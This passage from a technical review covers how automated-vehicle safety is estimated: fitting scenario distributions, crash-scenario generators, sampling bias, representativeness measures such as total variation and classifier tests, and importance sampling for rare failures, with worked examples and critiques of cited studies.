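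In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025), TNO researchers De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp tested whether the choice between a flow and KDE affects estimated risk. They took 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and described each by four parameters: the forward speeds of both cars, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and the initial distance between the cars. They fitted both estimators 50 times at each of several sample sizes, from a tenth of the cut-ins upwards.

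The flow assigned a higher probability than KDE to the cut-ins left out of the sample, and the difference was clear once the sample contained more than 30 per cent of the data. The researchers then compared the two methods on only the extreme cut-ins, which were those that no other cut-in exceeded on all four parameters, or that had no other cut-in below them on all four. KDE did better on these when the sample contained up to 40 per cent of the data, and the two were about equal with larger samples.

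Finally, they estimated how often a simulated driver would collide in cut-ins drawn from each distribution. The collision probability was roughly 40 times higher with KDE, a difference that matters to anyone who has to approve a vehicle. At five cut-ins per hour, a collision in one of 100,000 cut-ins means one every 20,000 hours, while a probability 40 times lower means one every 800,000 hours.

Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because there is no record of how often this simulated driver would crash on those motorways. But there is good reason to suspect KDE, because its bumps widen the whole distribution, with the largest effect far from the centre. Suppose a parameter really follows a Gaussian. A common rule of thumb for four parameters gives a bandwidth of about 0.47 standard deviations with 292 examples and 0.35 with 2,916. On average, KDE then overstates the probability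 of values more than five standard deviations above the mean by a factor of about ten with the smaller sample and four with the larger. This agrees with the researchers' finding that KDE's collision estimate fell as they added data.

But the flow's estimate also fell with more data, and the flow may give extreme cut-ins too little probability. The test on extreme cut-ins can't settle this, partly because it includes harmless extremes, such as very long gaps. The spread of the results can't settle it either, because a biased method can repeat the same error 50 times. With all the data, KDE gave almost the same estimate every time only because it has no random starting point. Both estimates also leave out drivers who cut in and then brake, because the researchers assumed that the car cutting in keeps a constant forward speed.

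### Why tails are the hardest part to fit

Collisions mostly happen at unusual parameter values, in the tails of the distribution, where there are few data. A type of cut-in that occurs once in 10,000 cut-ins has a 75 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 2,916. Standard fitting methods also give the most weight to the region where most of the data lie, so two curves can fit almost equally well and still give very different probabilities for rare events.

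Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, propose a formula for one kind of tail. They model how unpredictably vehicles accelerate, which affects how a scenario develops but isn't itself a distribution of scenarios. A neural network predicts the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. They then measure how many predicted standard deviations the real acceleration is from the predicted mean. The probability of a deviation larger than $\sigma$ in either direction is

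$$\delta(\sigma) = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k}, \qquad a > 0,\ k < 0$$

where $a$ sets the scale and $k$ determines how slowly the tail falls. Chen and colleagues find that $a$ can usually stay at 5, and $k$ then averages about −0.21 for both human drivers and automated vehicles. With these values, 3.7 per cent of deviations exceed five standard deviations and 0.05 per cent exceed twenty. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one, fewer than one in a million exceed even five.

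The power law, fitted to data from the United States, Europe and China, explained about 97 per cent of the variation on average and 74 per cent in the worst case. Deviations beyond five standard deviations occurred 0.88 times as often as the power law predicted, but about 71,000 times as often as the Gaussian predicted. The predictions of two standard distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t, were wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

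The comparison with the Gaussian overstates how much the shape of the tail matters at five standard deviations. If the Gaussian had a standard deviation of one, a ratio of 71,000 means that about 4 per cent of real deviations exceeded five predicted standard deviations. No distribution with a standard deviation of one can put much more than that beyond five, so the network's predicted standard deviations were probably too small. The power law with $a = 5$ and $k = -0.21$ has a standard deviation of about 2.2. A Gaussian that wide would put 2.3 per cent of deviations beyond five, compared with 3.7 per cent for the power law. The shape of the tail makes a large difference only further out.

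But the power law is also uncertain further into the tail. At two of the six highD sites, the fitted formulas give similar percentages of deviations in forward acceleration beyond five standard deviations (1.4 and 1.6 per cent), but their percentages beyond twenty differ by a factor of 15. In four of the 27 fits, $k$ is below −0.5, which implies an infinite variance. Tyres limit how hard a car can brake or accelerate, so the formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large deviations.

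Chen and colleagues also ran traffic simulations. With Gaussian deviations, human-driven vehicles had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With power-law deviations, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about two in reality. For automated vehicles, the power law gave 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of 0.6 to 1.0. The power law is clearly the better of the two models, and Chen and colleagues didn't adjust the simulator to match the real crash rates. But judging by the reported test statistic for human drivers, 0.88, the figure of 3.1 seems to come from only about four simulated crashes, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.8 to 8 per million miles.

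### Generators that aim to match recorded crashes

Ordinary recordings contain almost no crashes, so some researchers use crash data. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which turns ordinary traffic scenes into crashes. A vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, receives a scene from the nuScenes recordings and statistics on how common different crash types are. It picks a vehicle that could plausibly endanger the vehicle under test. CrashSim then retrieves a similar crash or near-crash from an American naturalistic driving study, and a generative model steers the chosen vehicle along a comparable path.

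CrashSim reproduces the mix of crash types fairly well. For five broad groups, such as lane-change and intersection conflicts, the total variation distance from real crashes is 0.093, so the share of any group or combination of groups is off by at most 9.3 percentage points. Without the vision-language model, the distance is 0.281. Across 16 narrower types, Peng and colleagues find that CrashSim matches real crashes better than two competing generators but produces too many lane-change crashes, which they attribute to the many vehicles in adjacent lanes in nuScenes.

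The behaviour before impact is less accurate, because generated drivers react too little or too late. In real crashes, emergency reactions such as hard braking make up 32 per cent of the sequence of events that Peng and colleagues analyse. In CrashSim they make up 22 per cent, or 12 per cent without the retrieved crashes.

A realistic mix of crash types also leaves out all the driving that ended without a crash or near-crash, so it is not an operational distribution. The real crashes involved human drivers, while an automated vehicle may avoid most rear-end collisions but have trouble at intersections. Peng and colleagues built their dataset of more than 4,000 scenarios with the vehicle under test following its recorded path. A driving system chooses its own path when they test it, so the mix of crashes can differ. The dataset is more useful for comparing systems' weaknesses, and the five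 systems they tested differed much more on it than on nuScenes.

*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAG, another generator. CRAG is designed to learn from human crash data, but the experiments use synthetic collisions. For motorways, the researchers combined highD vehicles that had been in the same place at different times. For intersections, they ran a simulator until vehicles collided. They collected 7,000 examples each of front impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes, so each type makes up a third of the training data, however common it is on the road.

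CRAG learns a compressed description of these collisions, then adjusts a model of normal driving until it produces a collision of the requested type. On motorways, it produced the requested left sideswipe in 14.7 per cent of runs, compared with 1.2 per cent for a simpler method. For front impacts, it succeeded in only 0.6 per cent of runs, against 1.6 per cent for the simpler method. Lu and colleagues measure realism by comparing the vehicles' final positions with those in the training data, and CRAG's are mostly closer than the simpler method's. Since the training collisions are synthetic, this comparison can't show that the generated ones resemble real crashes. Lu and colleagues plan to use real accident data.

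### Bias in the recordings

Every estimator in this section relies on the assumption that the recordings are a random sample of the traffic a system will meet. If they aren't, a better estimator will describe the recorded traffic more exactly, but it won't correct the sampling bias.

The 63 hours with 20 drivers were all recorded on one route, so the rate of 4.6 cut-ins per hour applies only to that route. The drivers also knew they were in a study. If they left longer gaps than usual, other cars would have had more room to cut in, and both the exposure and the distribution of gaps would be wrong for ordinary drivers. An automated vehicle that keeps a different following distance would also have a different exposure. Long-term studies in which volunteers drive their own cars are less artificial, but people who accept cameras in their cars may drive more carefully than people who refuse.

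Drones film everyone who passes, which avoids the problem of drivers behaving differently because they know they are being recorded. However, each drone covers only a few hundred metres of road, and operators rarely fly in heavy rain, strong wind or darkness. If a dataset contains no rainy nights, none of the estimators can recover how drivers cut in on rainy nights. Traffic also changes after the recording ends, so De Gelder and colleagues recommend continuing to collect new scenarios by monitoring deployed vehicles.

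Detection rules also bias the estimate. The 2022 study counts a cut-in only when another car changes lanes and becomes the leading vehicle. A driver who starts to move in, notices the danger and swerves back never becomes the leading vehicle, so the rule leaves out some of the closest calls.

Sensors and software can also miss dangerous cases more often than ordinary ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 cut-ins are very close. If the software detects 90 per cent of the ordinary ones but only 60 per cent of the close ones, perhaps because the other car enters the sensors' view late, it finds 891 ordinary and six close cut-ins. The exposure estimate is then about 10 per cent too low, which may not matter much, but the estimated rate of close cut-ins is 40 per cent too low. Someone has to watch part of the recordings and count by hand to discover this, and they would have to find about 1,000 cut-ins to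 see ten close ones.

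## How is the representativeness of a test set measured and corrected?

Once analysts have estimated how often scenarios occur in operation, they can measure how far a test set departs from that estimate, usually with a distance between probability distributions that is zero when the two agree. This distance helps someone estimate a failure rate only if they know how large an error in that rate it allows.

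### Two distances for scenario categories

Suppose scenarios fall into a finite number of categories, with shares $p_i$ in operation and $t_i$ in the test set. The total variation distance is

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - t_i|$$

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' shares in each category. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of categories. The sum is halved because shares that are too high in some categories make others too low by the same total, so every mismatch is counted twice.

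The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m_i = (p_i + t_i)/2$:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i t_i \log_2\frac{t_i}{m_i}$$

It also ranges from 0 to 1 but depends on the ratios between shares, so it changes more when a category is missing. The table shows this for three invented test sets.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
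|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 70% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Test set with extra fog | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| Test set with extra rain | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Test set without fog | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.026 |

The last two test sets each misplace 5 per cent of the probability, so their total variation distances are equal, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 11 times larger for the one without fog.

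Both measures depend on how engineers define the categories. A test set with 70 per cent clear weather, 5 per cent rain and 25 per cent fog has a total variation distance of 0.20 from operation. If the engineers merge rain and fog into "adverse weather", the distance drops to zero, although the test set still has five times as much fog as operation.

Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla (2019), in *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, assess representativeness with a hypothesis test that compares a scenario catalogue with recorded data, and they point out that the result depends on how the data were recorded. A catalogue can have a distance of zero from recordings made in summer and still include no scenarios with ice.

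### From a distance to an error in the failure rate

Total variation distance limits how wrong an unweighted failure rate can be. If the system fails with probability $F_i$ in category $i$, then

$$\Big|\sum_i t_i F_i - \sum_i p_i F_i\Big| \le D_{\text{TV}}$$

The worst case is a system that always fails in the categories the test set overrepresents and never fails in the others. The same bound holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, which is why *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022), a paper on learning distributions from samples, uses $D_{\text{TV}}$ to measure closeness. If the failure chances all lie between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, the bound shrinks to $(F_{\max} - F_{\min})\,D_{\text{TV}}$.

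The city laboratory tested system A equally often in three classes, and its test set had a distance of 0.66 from operation. A's chance of failure ranged from 0.01 to 20 per cent across these classes, so the bound on the error was about 13 percentage points, and the actual error was 7 points.

The bound gives almost no protection when failure rates are small. Suppose a test set matches operation perfectly, except that it omits a category making up 0.2 per cent of exposure, in which the system fails 10 per cent of the time. The total variation distance is 0.002 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence about 0.001, but the omitted category adds $0.002 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$ to the failure probability. If the system fails once in 100,000 scenarios elsewhere, the tests give an estimated failure probability of 0.00001, while the true one is 0.00021, 21 times as high.

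To rule out an error of 0.00001 for every possible system, engineers would need a distance below 0.00001, which they could not verify. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, proves that the number of observations needed to learn a distribution grows with the number of categories and with the inverse square of the permitted distance. For 32 equally common categories, a permitted distance of 0.00001 would require roughly 50 billion recorded scenarios.

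However, a test set that is far from operation can still be used if its importance weights are known, because weighting can remove the bias. In the weather example, the test set with extra fog needs weights of 1.4 for clear weather, 0.83 for rain and 0.25 for fog. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 of these weighted tests are about as informative as 830 unweighted ones. The test set without fog is only a quarter as far from operation, but weighting can't correct it because it has no fog tests to weight.

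### Lists of concrete scenarios

Total variation distance doesn't work on raw lists of measured values. Two lists of gaps almost never share an exact number, so their distance is 1 even if every gap in one list is within a centimetre of a gap in the other.

In their 2022 study of recorded braking events and cut-ins, de Gelder and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to compare two lists of values. If each list is a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other. For example, the distance between the gaps 10, 20 and 30 metres and the gaps 12, 22 and 28 metres is 2 metres.

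To score a generator, they build it from 80 per cent of the recordings and compare its output with the other 20 per cent. A generator that simply repeats its training data does very well on this comparison, because both parts of the recordings come from the same traffic. It would be useless for finding out how a vehicle handles anything that wasn't recorded, and the held-out recordings (only 58 in the case of cut-ins) are too few to expose what is missing. De Gelder and colleagues add a penalty for being closer to the training data than to the held-out data:

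$$M = W(Z, G) + \beta\,\big[W(Z, G) - W(X, G)\big]$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, $G$ the generated scenarios, $X$ the training data and $Z$ the held-out data, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

If the training gaps are 10, 20 and 30 metres and the held-out gaps are 12, 22 and 28, a generator that copies the training gaps is on average 2 metres from the held-out data and 0 from the training data, so it scores $2 + 0.25 \times (2 - 0) = 2.5$. One that produces 12, 19 and 31 metres is also 2 metres from the held-out data, but it is 1.33 from the training data, so it scores $2 + 0.25 \times (2 - 1.33) = 2.17$. Lower is better, so the penalty favours the second generator even though both are equally far from the held-out data. With the real braking events, copying and the researchers' own method were also about equally far from the held-out data, but copying scored 0.967 and their method 0.843.

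To check the penalty, they generated artificial traffic from a known distribution, so they could draw as many held-out scenarios as they liked. Copying again scored better on the plain distance with a small held-out set, but their method scored better with 10,000 held-out scenarios. For cut-ins, adding the penalty to the small-set distance raised its correlation with the more reliable 10,000-scenario distance from 0.824 to 0.987. However, the artificial traffic came from their own method, which probably gave that method an advantage. They also don't know why a penalty weight of about 0.25 works best, so other data may need a different weight.

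The score is suitable for choosing between generators, but it has no natural pass mark and doesn't limit the error in an estimated failure rate. Shortening a gap by 20 centimetres barely changes the score but can turn a near miss into a collision. Leaving out emergency stops that make up one braking event in 1,000 also changes the score very little.

### Scarce operational data

All of these distances are calculated as if the recorded shares were the true ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues drop that assumption and report a range of distances instead of a single value.

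Their method starts from a prior, which is a guess $y_i$ at the share of each category, together with a strength $n_0$, the number of observations that the guess is worth. They express the prior as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. If analysts then observe $n$ operational scenarios, of which $c_i$ belong to category $i$, the expected share becomes

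$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_i] = \frac{n_0\,y_i + c_i}{n_0 + n}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior guess and the observed share. Nobody knows exactly how strongly to weight the guess, so the researchers repeat the calculation for a range of strengths. The method is called imprecise because it uses a set of priors instead of one, and these can differ in both the guess and its strength.

Suppose experts expect 60 per cent clear weather, 30 per cent rain and 10 per cent fog, and a vehicle then records 28 clear, 10 rainy and 2 foggy scenes. For the test set with extra fog, the total variation distance is 0.19 if the experts' expectations are given a strength of 5, and 0.17 if they are given a strength of 20. With ten times as many recorded scenes in the same proportions, the two distances are closer together, at 0.199 and 0.195.

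Such a range reflects uncertainty about the prior but not sampling error, because it uses only the expected shares. After 40 scenes, with a prior strength of 5, the true share of clear weather could plausibly lie between about 55 and 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the distance would be 0.30, well outside the range of 0.17 to 0.19.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also calculate the distance only at the two ends of the strength range, reasoning that the smallest and largest values occur there. The largest value always does, but the smallest can fall between them. Suppose 60 per cent of a test set is in clear weather, the experts expect 50 per cent, and seven of ten recorded scenes are clear. The distance is 0.033 at strengths of 5 and 20, but at a strength of 10 the expected share is exactly 60 per cent and the distance is zero. The mistake is fairly harmless for safety purposes, where the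 largest distance matters most.

### The example with 1,600 scenarios

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate the method on 1,600 artificial scenarios in 32 categories. They deliberately made the test set differ from their prior by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3 and night by 1.25, with smaller increases for heavy traffic and low speeds. Yet they report total variation distances of only 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.0045 at prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20, and they call the test set "highly representative" of the inferred target domain.

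The likely reason for such small distances is that the test set's own counts also served as the operational data. The paper uses one symbol for both sets of counts and gives no separate operational ones. If the two are the same, then $c_i = n\,t_i$, and subtracting $t_i$ from the expected share gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_i] - t_i = \frac{n_0\,y_i + n\,t_i}{n_0 + n} - t_i = \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n}\,(y_i - t_i)$$

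Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the distance does too:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(t, \mathbb{E}[\theta]) = \frac{n_0}{n_0 + 1600}\; D_{\text{TV}}(t, y)$$

The last factor, the distance between the test set and the prior guess, doesn't depend on the strength. Dividing each reported distance by $n_0/(n_0+1600)$ should therefore give the same number.

| Prior strength $n_0$ | $n_0/(n_0+1600)$ | Reported distance | Reported distance divided by the factor |
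|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00312 | 0.00114 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00621 | 0.00227 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 0.01235 | 0.00452 | 0.366 |

It does, almost exactly. A fourth reported value, 0.0031 at a strength of 15, is slightly off the pattern, which predicts 0.0034.

A second check is to compare the reported distance with the distance expected from chance. If the researchers had drawn 1,600 independent operational scenarios from a domain with exactly the same shares as the test set, random variation alone would have produced a distance of about 0.05, roughly 20 times the distance reported at a strength of 10.

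The example uses the test set's own counts as the operational data, so the distance approaches zero as the test set grows, whatever the test set contains. The example therefore illustrates the method without showing that the test set is representative. The constant in the last column suggests that the test set is far from the assumed operating conditions. The constant's exact size is unclear, because the probabilities and multipliers printed in the paper give about 0.11 instead of 0.37. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that a test set and an estimate of the target domain often come from the same limited data, which can conceal shared biases, and they plan to address this.

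### Letting a classifier look for differences

Categories capture only the differences that someone thought to define. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a classifier to look for differences without predefined categories. They label each example with the sample it came from, train the classifier on part of the data to predict the label, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be near 50 per cent, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ held-out examples.

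The accuracy also has a direct link to total variation distance. If $a^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier and both samples are equally large, then

$$D_{\text{TV}} = 2\left(a^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For the test set with extra fog, the best rule is to guess "operation" when the weather is clear and "test set" otherwise. It is right for 70 per cent of operational scenes and 50 per cent of test scenes, or 60 per cent overall, which gives the distance of 0.20 shown in the table.

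A trained classifier may be worse than the best possible one, so in practice the formula gives a lower bound on the distance. According to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), the shortfall is exactly twice the classifier's excess error rate. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, prefer such bounds to simply concluding that two samples differ, because two real samples seldom come from exactly the same distribution. But a developer who wants to show that a test set is representative needs an upper bound, and low accuracy can't provide one because it may mean either that the two sets are alike or that the classifier is weak.

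The classifier two-sample test is also a poor way to find a missing category. If the test set omits a category that makes up 0.2 per cent of exposure, the best possible accuracy rises only from 50 to 50.1 per cent. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for statistical power, a classifier with that accuracy would need about 1.5 million held-out scenarios for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the omission. An engineer who checks recorded scenarios against the test set's list of categories could notice the omission at the first scenario from the missing category.

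### Road tests by Tsinghua University and DiDi

In a 2026 study, Lu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, applied the classifier test to real road tests. They compared only drives with the same software version, so differences between two sets of recordings came mainly from the traffic and the roads.

The main dataset contains about 177,000 recorded cut-ins, each 10 to 15 seconds long. A neural network compresses each recording into 64 numbers, and a classifier uses those numbers to predict which of two sets the recording belongs to. It was right 53.3 per cent of the time when the sets came from different weeks in the same region, and 66.5 per cent of the time when they came from different regions in the same week. These accuracies correspond to total variation distances of at least 0.067 and 0.33. The compression may have removed further differences,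 so the true distances could be larger. Six kinds of classifier gave somewhat different accuracies, but all six gave a larger distance between regions than between weeks.

When the overall difference is moderate, Lu and colleagues look for the kinds of scenario responsible for it:

1. They take each recording's nearest neighbours, as measured by the 64 numbers, and check whether one of the two sets is clearly overrepresented among them.
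2. They combine the neighbourhoods with significant differences into separate regions.
3. Within each region, they give the first set's recordings an importance weight, up to a cap, to match the second set.
4. Everywhere else, they leave the weight at 1.

Most recordings keep a weight of 1, which limits the damage from badly estimated weights. From one week to another, the search found more U-turns after a change of route, more cut-ins by large vehicles, and temporary roadworks that made the test vehicle slow down. Engineers can check explanations like these against their own records, which they couldn't do with a distance alone.

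### How well the correction worked

The clearest evidence comes from an artificial example in which the researchers knew both distributions. An event had a probability of 0.347 in the first set and 0.410 in the second. Reweighting the first set raised its figure to 0.392, which removed 71 per cent of the error.

For the cut-ins, the researchers used recordings from an earlier period to predict the rate of uncomfortable events in two later ones. After correction, the errors were 0.96 and 0.50 per cent of the true rates. But there was little to correct, since in the weekly comparison for which they give raw rates, uncomfortable events occurred in 6.24 per cent of the scenarios in one week and 6.08 per cent in the other, a relative difference of less than 3 per cent. The total variation bound is very loose here, because the distance was about 0.068 but the rate changed by only 0.0016.

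The method was also tested on full days of driving, with about 90,000 scenarios of many kinds per day. Reweighting reduced the error in the predicted rate of uncomfortable events from 4.21 to 0.63 per cent for the second day and from 6.49 to 0.97 per cent for the third. The method can't be expected to come this close every time, because each day had only about 1,000 uncomfortable events. If the events were independent, the rates on two days of identical traffic would typically differ by about 4 per cent by chance, which is more than either reweighted error.

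Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because the measure of discomfort is DiDi's own. It combines data on the test vehicle and surrounding traffic into a score and counts an event when the score passes a threshold. The study also doesn't test the correction on crashes, which are so much rarer than uncomfortable events that most regions would contain none to weight.

The local results depend heavily on how the recordings are compressed. The search found no regions when each recording was compressed to 128 numbers instead of 64, or when 64 numbers were used with a common extra constraint on the network's training. With 10 numbers, it found fragments that hardly overlapped with the original regions. The classifier still detected an overall difference in all these versions, so the evidence that the traffic changed is much stronger than the evidence about which scenarios changed. In this comparison,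 the corrected estimates were off by about 0.0015 with both 10 and 64 numbers. At an event rate of about 6 per cent, that would be a relative error of 2.4 per cent, considerably larger than the errors in the main experiment.

Lu and colleagues also don't reweight the data when the classifier's accuracy is clearly above 60 per cent, because they consider the differences too widespread to localise. The accuracy for the comparison between regions is 66.5 per cent, which is over this limit. A company that wants to use tests in one city to predict how its vehicles will do in another would learn from this method that the traffic differs, but wouldn't get a corrected event rate.

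## How can rare failures be measured without billions of test miles?

Drawing scenarios at random from real traffic and counting the failures needs no importance weights, but it takes an enormous number of tests when failures are rare.

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests. It passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it does, the 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

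$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of about 0.3 per cent. The rule also works for miles driven.

Liu and colleagues give the crash rate of human drivers in Michigan as 3.00 per million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle crashes less often than that, a developer needs to drive it a million miles without a crash. Even a vehicle with half the human crash rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a crash, and a vehicle with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 per cent chance.

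Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, start from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that self-driving cars have a rate no higher than this, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes their illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

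Those miles would only give an upper limit on the death rate. To measure the rate itself with a standard error of 10 per cent, a developer would have to observe about 100 deaths, which takes over 9 billion miles if the vehicle is as safe as an average driver. Kalra and Paddock estimate that developers would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim, and conclude that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence.

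*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to the same mailing list, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety, so the better question is how much the test miles add to that confidence. For example, suppose engineers are 80 per cent sure that a vehicle has 0.3 crashes per million miles, and expect the rate to be 3 if they are wrong. After half a million miles without a crash, they can be 94 per cent sure of the lower rate. If they were only 50 per cent sure at first, the same miles would make them 79 per cent sure. The message acknowledges that the result depends on this initial confidence, and says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

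### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling needs far fewer tests because it samples dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. In the simplest case, a system always fails in one scenario, which has a probability $p$ of one in a million, and never fails otherwise. Without importance sampling, the relative standard error after $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs.

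Now let the engineers propose this scenario in a tenth of the runs and draw the rest from ordinary traffic. Each failure has a weight of $0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001$. The relative error depends on how often failures occur in the tests, which is now $q = 0.1$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{nq}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.1\,n}} = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 900$$

About 90 of the 900 runs fail, and the estimate is $90 \times 0.00001/900$, or one in a million.

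This example overstates the method's benefit, because engineers who already know the dangerous scenario and its probability hardly need 900 runs. More realistically, they might know a class of scenarios with a probability of one in 10,000, in which the system fails 1 per cent of the time. If they draw half their tests from this class, they need about 20,000 runs for the same precision, still 5,000 times fewer than with plain sampling, provided the system doesn't fail outside this class.

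### The probability of a whole drive

To calculate the weight of a single cut-in, engineers can take its probability in traffic from a fitted distribution of gaps and speeds. For a drive among dozens of other vehicles, they build it up from the drivers' individual moves:

$$P(x) = P(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T} P(u_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting position and speed of every vehicle, $s_k$ is the situation at step $k$, and $u_k$ contains the surrounding drivers' moves at that step.

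In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) estimated these probabilities for motorway traffic. They used recordings that instrumented cars in Michigan made on dry roads in daylight, which contained over 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. Each simulated driver has 33 possible moves every second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of a move is how often recorded drivers made it in a similar situation.

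The product is valid only if each move depends on the current situation and not on what happened before. Real drivers don't quite behave like this. Someone looking at a phone, for example, stays distracted for several seconds, but a model based only on positions and speeds doesn't carry the distraction over from one second to the next. Feng and colleagues also assume that all drivers choose their moves independently and complete every lane change within one second.

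### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

Another problem with standard models of human driving is that their drivers almost never crash. Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, therefore add mistakes. In their simulated city traffic, each vehicle has a small probability at every step of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. These lapses can lead to dangerous cut-ins, collisions at roundabouts and vehicles running red lights.

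They then tune the frequency of each kind of mistake until the simulated crashes match the recorded ones. Let $R_k$ be the recorded frequency of crash type $k$, and $A_{k,i}$ the contribution of mistake $i$ to it. The researchers look for factors $I_i$ by which to multiply the probability of each mistake:

$$\min_{I}\ \sum_k \Big|\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i - R_k\Big|$$

This assumes that doubling a mistake's frequency doubles the crashes it causes, which is roughly true only for small adjustments. The method therefore keeps each factor between 0.5 and 2, reruns the simulation and repeats the procedure.

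### One vehicle at a time

Even with these mistakes, crashes in simulated traffic are as rare as real ones, so the researchers make selected vehicles more dangerous. Changing every vehicle's behaviour would be a bad idea. Feng and colleagues cite a lower limit on the variance of a weighted result:

$$\sigma^2 \ge P_{\text{fail}}^2\,\big(e^{D}-1\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the test distribution is from the best possible one, and grows with the number of moves that the researchers alter. If each altered move adds 0.1 to $D$, a relative error of 10 per cent takes at least 170 runs with ten altered moves, but at least 2.2 million with 100.

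Feng and colleagues therefore alter only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They justify this with American accident data from 2018, in which about 91.5 per cent of fatal injuries occurred in crashes of one or two vehicles. To find the most dangerous vehicle, they calculate the criticality of each possible move $u$:

$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s, u)$$

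The second factor depends on how the vehicle under test will react, which the testers don't know in advance. They estimate it with a surrogate, a simpler driving model that stands in for the real system. The vehicle with the highest total criticality then chooses its next move from a mixture of its natural behaviour and its dangerous moves:

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\,P(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{\sum_{u'} V(u' \mid s)}$$

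The table applies this to an invented vehicle in the next lane, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Move | Probability in traffic | Predicted chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in sharply | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0002 | 33.4% | 0.003 |
| Cut in gently | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | 17.2% | 0.058 |
| Stay in lane | 98.9% | 0% | 0 | 49.5% | 2 |

The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at its critical moments. All other moves have the same probability in the test as in traffic, so their probabilities cancel out.

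The first term of the mixture is essential because it lets every move that can happen in traffic also happen in the test. Without it, the vehicle in the table would never stay in its lane, and the test could never expose a crash that the surrogate didn't predict. The 2026 methodology paper by Liu and colleagues omits this term and gives $\varepsilon$ as 3,000, so the printed probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1.

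The formula probably doesn't describe what the researchers ran. According to their May 2025 version, they multiply the predicted crash probabilities by 3,000 and cap the result at 0.1 for intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. If the vehicle behaves naturally the rest of the time, what they ran includes the term missing from the formula.

### 500 to 6,000 times fewer tests

Feng and colleagues checked the method by comparing it with plain sampling. They tested two simulated automated vehicles in stretches of 400 metres. One vehicle was based on standard driving models, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. Each test series continued until the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 30 per cent of the estimated accident rate.

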